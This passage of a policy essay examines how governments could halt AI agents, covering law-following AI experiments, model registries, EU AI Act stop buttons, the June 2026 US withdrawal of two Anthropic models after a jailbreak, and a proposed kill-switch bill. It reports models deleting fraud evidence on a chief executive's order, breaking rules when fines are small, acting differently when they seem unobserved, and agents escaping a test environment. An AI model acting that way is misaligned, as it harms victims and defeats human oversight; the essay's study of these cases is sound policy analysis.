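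These statutes may leave room for legal actors. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. An agent with obligations but no rights seems to fall outside that definition, though a court might disagree. Idaho's statute, which Liebman quotes, simply provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood".

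### Do agents obey the law?

Developers were already telling their models to obey the law when O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote. In early 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, required them to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's constitution for Claude included a preference for responses with the least connection to illegal activity. Both companies have since issued new versions, Anthropic in January 2026 and OpenAI in October. Experiments show how closely models follow such rules.

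Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, came close to testing the henchman scenario. He told 16 models that they were monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, and should obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to meet the chief executive, and then called for help from the basement, bleeding. The chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages. In ten runs each, 12 models deleted evidence at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run. The study used only one scenario, with a prompt that strongly encouraged obedience, but the models differed too much for chance to explain.

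Milder temptation can also lead models to break rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest of these charged $5,200, against $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time. When the prompt added that a violation carried a $2,400 fine but was unlikely to be caught, compliance fell in seven models, and in Gemini 3 Flash it dropped from 100% to 34%. Some of the models behaved like Holmes's bad man once they knew the penalty and the low risk of being caught. This is a problem for any plan that relies on sanctions after the fact, because an agent that learns of a small fine may treat it as a fee.

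Across all the conditions, including pressure from managers and other staff, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. The results are more encouraging for the use of recorded reasoning as evidence, because in 96% of more than 6,000 violations the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking.

Agents also break the law because they don't check whether their actions are legal. In *Copyright-Bench*, by Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), 11 models chose images for websites, merchandise and pitch decks from a pool in which half the images were under copyright. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the models picked a protected image in roughly 38% to 50% of runs, compared with about 36% for human volunteers. In a sample of 100 violations, about 45% came from agents that never opened the file with the copyright notice. Instructions to respect intellectual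 property cut the models' rate to between 10% and 25%, while the volunteers' rate fell almost to zero.

The more revealing test for law-following AI was one in which the user said not to worry about licences. Violations rose among people and all four open-weight models, which are published for download, but fell in all seven proprietary models, perhaps because the word "licences" was a reminder.

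Showing an agent the relevant law may not make it much more likely to comply. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 harmless requests that they could carry out legally or illegally under EU law. The models acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of the runs counted. Adding the relevant legislation to the prompt of the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no difference. The researchers discarded many runs because the model did not use the necessary tool, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

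Many of these models are now well behind the leading ones. The results still support O'Keefe and his co-authors' claim that agents won't follow the law by default, and the best scores suggest that developers can do much better. But Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while it appears to be observed. In one experiment she cites, five of 25 models were more likely to produce harmful output when they seemed to treat the situation as real use rather than a test. She therefore wants monitoring to continue after deployment, along with powers to restrict or shut down an agent that fails.

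### Who decides what the law is?

O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer law to a developer's ethics as a constraint on agents, because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about it. Hernandez Delgado doubts that law and ethics can be separated, because an agent that follows the letter of the law will look for loopholes. To follow its spirit instead, the agent has to judge what a rule is for, which brings back the moral reasoning that the law was supposed to replace.

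When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading or predict what a court would decide. Predicting would tie the agent to how human judges read the law, but courts are unlikely to rule on some of the rules that bind the executive branch. Mistaken refusals can also do harm. For example, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it.

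The president in the vignette, Palmer, might also get around the safeguard by having lawyers declare the killing lawful. Presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and his co-authors list as an open question whether the cyber agents would have to accept such an interpretation. If they would, even for an order as plainly illegal as this one, the safeguard would fail in the case that best justifies it.

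Giving courts the final decision creates a different risk, since a single district judge might change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country at once. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest using panels of judges chosen at random from across the country.

Strict obedience can be unwelcome even when the law is clear. The workshop participants discussed how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Agents that obeyed every neglected regulation could give those rules effects that legislators never intended. Some disobedience is probably also necessary for law to develop, as O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge.

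They have no solution for governments that write unjust laws. In an autocracy, the government could make an agent that rigorously followed the law report dissidents, and the agent would refuse to help anyone resist.

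## Would registration let a government halt an agent?

An agent designed to follow the law has to judge for itself what the law requires. Hadfield and colleagues would instead require the developer to tell the government about its model, without changing how the model behaves. When their commentary appeared in July 2023, officials knew only what AI companies chose to disclose.

### The 2023 proposal

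Each country would keep a registry of generative AI models above a threshold based on capabilities and size, with size measured, for example, by the computing power used in training. Hadfield and colleagues wanted the threshold slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers would have to tell the registry, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not hand over the model or the data files, so the government could not switch the model off directly.

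Developers that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would face substantial penalties, "including, at a minimum, de-registration". Governments would also prohibit both developers and customers from deploying an unregistered model or using its services. Customers could ask for evidence of registration before buying.

Registration is mainly meant to show officials who is building which models, so that they can better enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. Hadfield and colleagues also make a democratic argument, that company executives with duties only to shareholders shouldn't have sole control over how fast such a technology spreads or what tests it must pass. They add that registration could later support licensing for some uses, such as models that manage the power grid, but they proposed no other substantive requirements for the time being.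 They contrasted their registry, which would protect trade secrets, with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

Of the three, Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, and Cuéllar has since agreed to join Anthropic as its Chief Global Affairs Officer.

### From de-registration to a halt

If using an unregistered model is unlawful, removing a model from the registry ends its lawful use, including by every agent that runs on it. This is an inference from the proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, who name de-registration as a penalty for bad disclosure but don't suggest it as a remedy for a misbehaving agent. If a developer described its model fully and honestly, the registry could have no ground for removing it even if agents built on it defrauded thousands of people.

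The disclosure duty covers known capabilities, and the model's tendency to cheat is not obviously a capability. A regulator might still argue that a developer who knew of the tendency and left it out had made an inadequate disclosure. A legislature that wanted to use de-registration against dangerous agents would do better to say so in the statute.

De-registration also wouldn't switch a model off. The developer would have to stop serving it, or customers would have to stop using it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops this part of the scheme. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The report proposes relying mainly on customers to check that a model is registered, as US pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. A public list would show which models are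 registered, and developers would receive digital certificates like those behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. Customers who used an unregistered model would risk a fine, as would developers who failed to register. For large companies, the fine could be a percentage of annual turnover.

McKernon and colleagues doubt that prosecuting ordinary users would be worth the money. They expect the ban to work best on businesses that build models into products such as phones and search engines. Many people get their AI agents from such businesses, so this approach suits agents fairly well. If a deployer's software checked the certificate before each task, withdrawing the certificate could stop the agents quickly. But the report proposes certificates only as proof of compliance, and a deployer who learned of a de-registration from the news might take days to act.

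Developers would register a model before deployment and review the entry twice a year. Besides the details in the 2023 proposal, an entry would cover security, the results of safety tests and whether the model is open-source. It would also describe how the developer monitors the model after release, which warning signs trigger a response and what that response is. An official could find out whether a developer had any plan for stopping its model, but the registry wouldn't require the plan to be good.

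Registries in other industries often come with stronger powers. US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must register, and the government inspects them and runs background checks on key staff. Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies must register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and the EU can restrict those that pose significant risks. In these cases, the power to stop something comes from rules attached to the registry. McKernon and colleagues don't want such rules for AI yet, because they consider the available safety tests and standards immature. But they list measures a registry could support later, including pauses in development and mandatory "on-off switches" for models above a certain level of capability.

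### One model, many agents

De-registration would be a blunt way to stop an agent, because one model can run many agents. Suppose the retail agent in Kolt's example and the agent that schedules a hospital's operating theatres use the same model. Removing the model from the registry would stop both. The developer would know that a sensible regulator would hesitate to do that over a problem as minor as missing garden furniture.

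It might not even stop the fraud, because the deployer can often switch the agent to a different model while keeping its instructions, stored records, and access to tools and accounts. If the new model is registered, the agent can keep running without breaking the registration rules.

Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers for individual agents, which would address part of this problem. A website or another agent could use an identifier to recognize that it is dealing with an AI agent, and the identifier could link to information about the underlying model and the people responsible for it. A cheated buyer could then report a specific agent, and its deployer could stop that agent without stopping the others. Kolt discusses identifiers, among other measures, under visibility.

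They also answer part of Jonathan Zittrain's worry about abandoned agents. An identifier can lead to the owner, but it can't show that whoever finds the agent has a right to stop it. Zittrain has suggested a standard way for agents to wind down after a certain time or number of actions. He has also suggested that agents designed to run indefinitely might need something like a number plate, as cars do, while more modest agents, like bicycles, would not. An expiry date seems more useful for abandoned agents, since it works even if nobody is still paying attention or has the authority to halt them.

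Hadfield's later work extends registration to autonomous agents themselves. An official could suspend a single agent's registration, which would be much less disruptive than de-registering its model. But an agent can create subagents in seconds, so registration would have to be automatic, and the registry might contain little information about most of them. People who use agents for crime would also have a strong reason to leave off their agents' identifiers. The best answer is probably for platforms and payment companies to turn away agents without one.

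### Stop buttons and withdrawals in EU law

The adopted EU AI Act is closer to the 2023 proposal than the draft was. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, which publishes a list of the models but must protect trade secrets. The Act's public database mainly covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants.

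Unlike the registry proposal, the Act deals directly with halting a system. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. National authorities can order companies to withdraw systems that present such a risk and break the Act's rules. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

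Most of this is not yet in force for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review, it delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, reports that systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, which already apply. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

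Even in 2028, these rules would probably not apply to Kolt's retail agent, because selling goods online is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its deployer would not have to register it or fit a stop button. The Commission could act against the underlying model, but a retail fraud is a weak reason for recalling a general-purpose model from the whole EU. The buyers would have to rely on consumer law.

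The closest thing US states have to a registry is a duty to file reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act doesn't give that office the power to suspend a model.

### How the US government withdrew two models without a registry

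In June 2026 the US government showed that a state can halt a model without a registry. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

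Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got Fable to write code exploiting one vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic later tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

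On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, it lifted all the controls, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. Access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often.

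The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The user never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives felt it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

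None of these doubts delayed the halt, because one company controlled both models and chose to comply at once. If the models had been published, the government would have had to find everyone running a copy.

A registry would probably have added little. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so officials already knew about the model and its developer. They lacked an agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the order on this ground, calling it arbitrary licensing imposed after the model's release.

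The episode also shows that halting a model is a blunt measure. An order about foreign nationals cut off Americans too. It stopped agents as well as chatbots, since Fable was available in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But Anthropic's other models stayed online, and a programmer could have given one of them the same task.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump had signed an executive order that created a "voluntary framework" to review the most advanced models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that courts would immediately frustrate a permit scheme that lacked plausible statutory backing. Yet on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The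 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer. This seems right, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best model overnight is likely to agree to a request.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but has not published it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers. By contrast, the registration system Hadfield and colleagues conceived would make the rules public and keep technical details confidential.

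Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a law that would let the government halt AI systems. Lieu's office announced the bill on 23 July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day.

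The bill allows a narrower response than de-registration, because the Secretary could order a company to suspend a single account or user and leave everyone else's agents running. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move work to a backup system, which would help the hospital in Kolt's example.

But the bill sets a high threshold for an incident. Unintended conduct by a system counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. If a thousand buyers each lost $40, the total of $40,000 would fall far short. Losing control of a system also counts, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The fraudulent retail agent is pursuing the goal its user set, by means the user didn't foresee, so its conduct might not qualify. The July attack on Hugging Face is another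 hard case, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI was testing its agents when they escaped. A court would have to decide whether the exclusion still applies once an agent has left the test environment.

### Evasion and published models

People who intend to do harm have little reason to register. Hadfield and colleagues expect this, and reply that a simple duty to register would separate developers willing to comply from those who evade it, and that law enforcement should look more closely at the evaders. That works if officials can find them. Training a very large model takes a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide, but running a copy takes much less.

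Open-weight models are harder to halt through de-registration. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from these models, but only at certain chokepoints. De-registration would have the same limit. A cloud company might stop hosting a de-registered model, but someone running it on a private machine could ignore the change.

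The US Constitution may also limit how a government can regulate published models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to do so. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme whether or not they do. A duty to file information is easier to defend than a ban on publishing, but de-registration turns that duty into something like a ban.

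### Drift into licensing and political misuse

Critics may also fear that registration will lead to licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and say that governments should add rules only where evidence shows a need. This is not entirely convincing, since their own list of later uses includes licensing, and the 2023 commentary calls registration "an important foundational step" towards it. A better reply is that the US ended up with something like licensing without a registry. The 2023 commentary had suggested that the Commerce Department could run a registry, and that export control law might allow a start without new legislation. Three years later, the department used that law to withdraw two models.

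The fear of political misuse is harder to answer. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory chokepoint will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with the institute about regulation, imagines the government secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's. Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad in June, when the Defense Department was fighting the company in court over the department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

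The Center for American Progress still accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to pair that power with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. A registry statute could add another limit by listing the grounds for de-registration, so that an official who disliked a company would at least have to find a fault in its filings. However, officials would still decide what counts as an inadequate disclosure, and developers of very large models will usually have omitted something from their filings.

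Judicial review may also come too late. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The June order lasted 18 days, and few appeals are decided that quickly.
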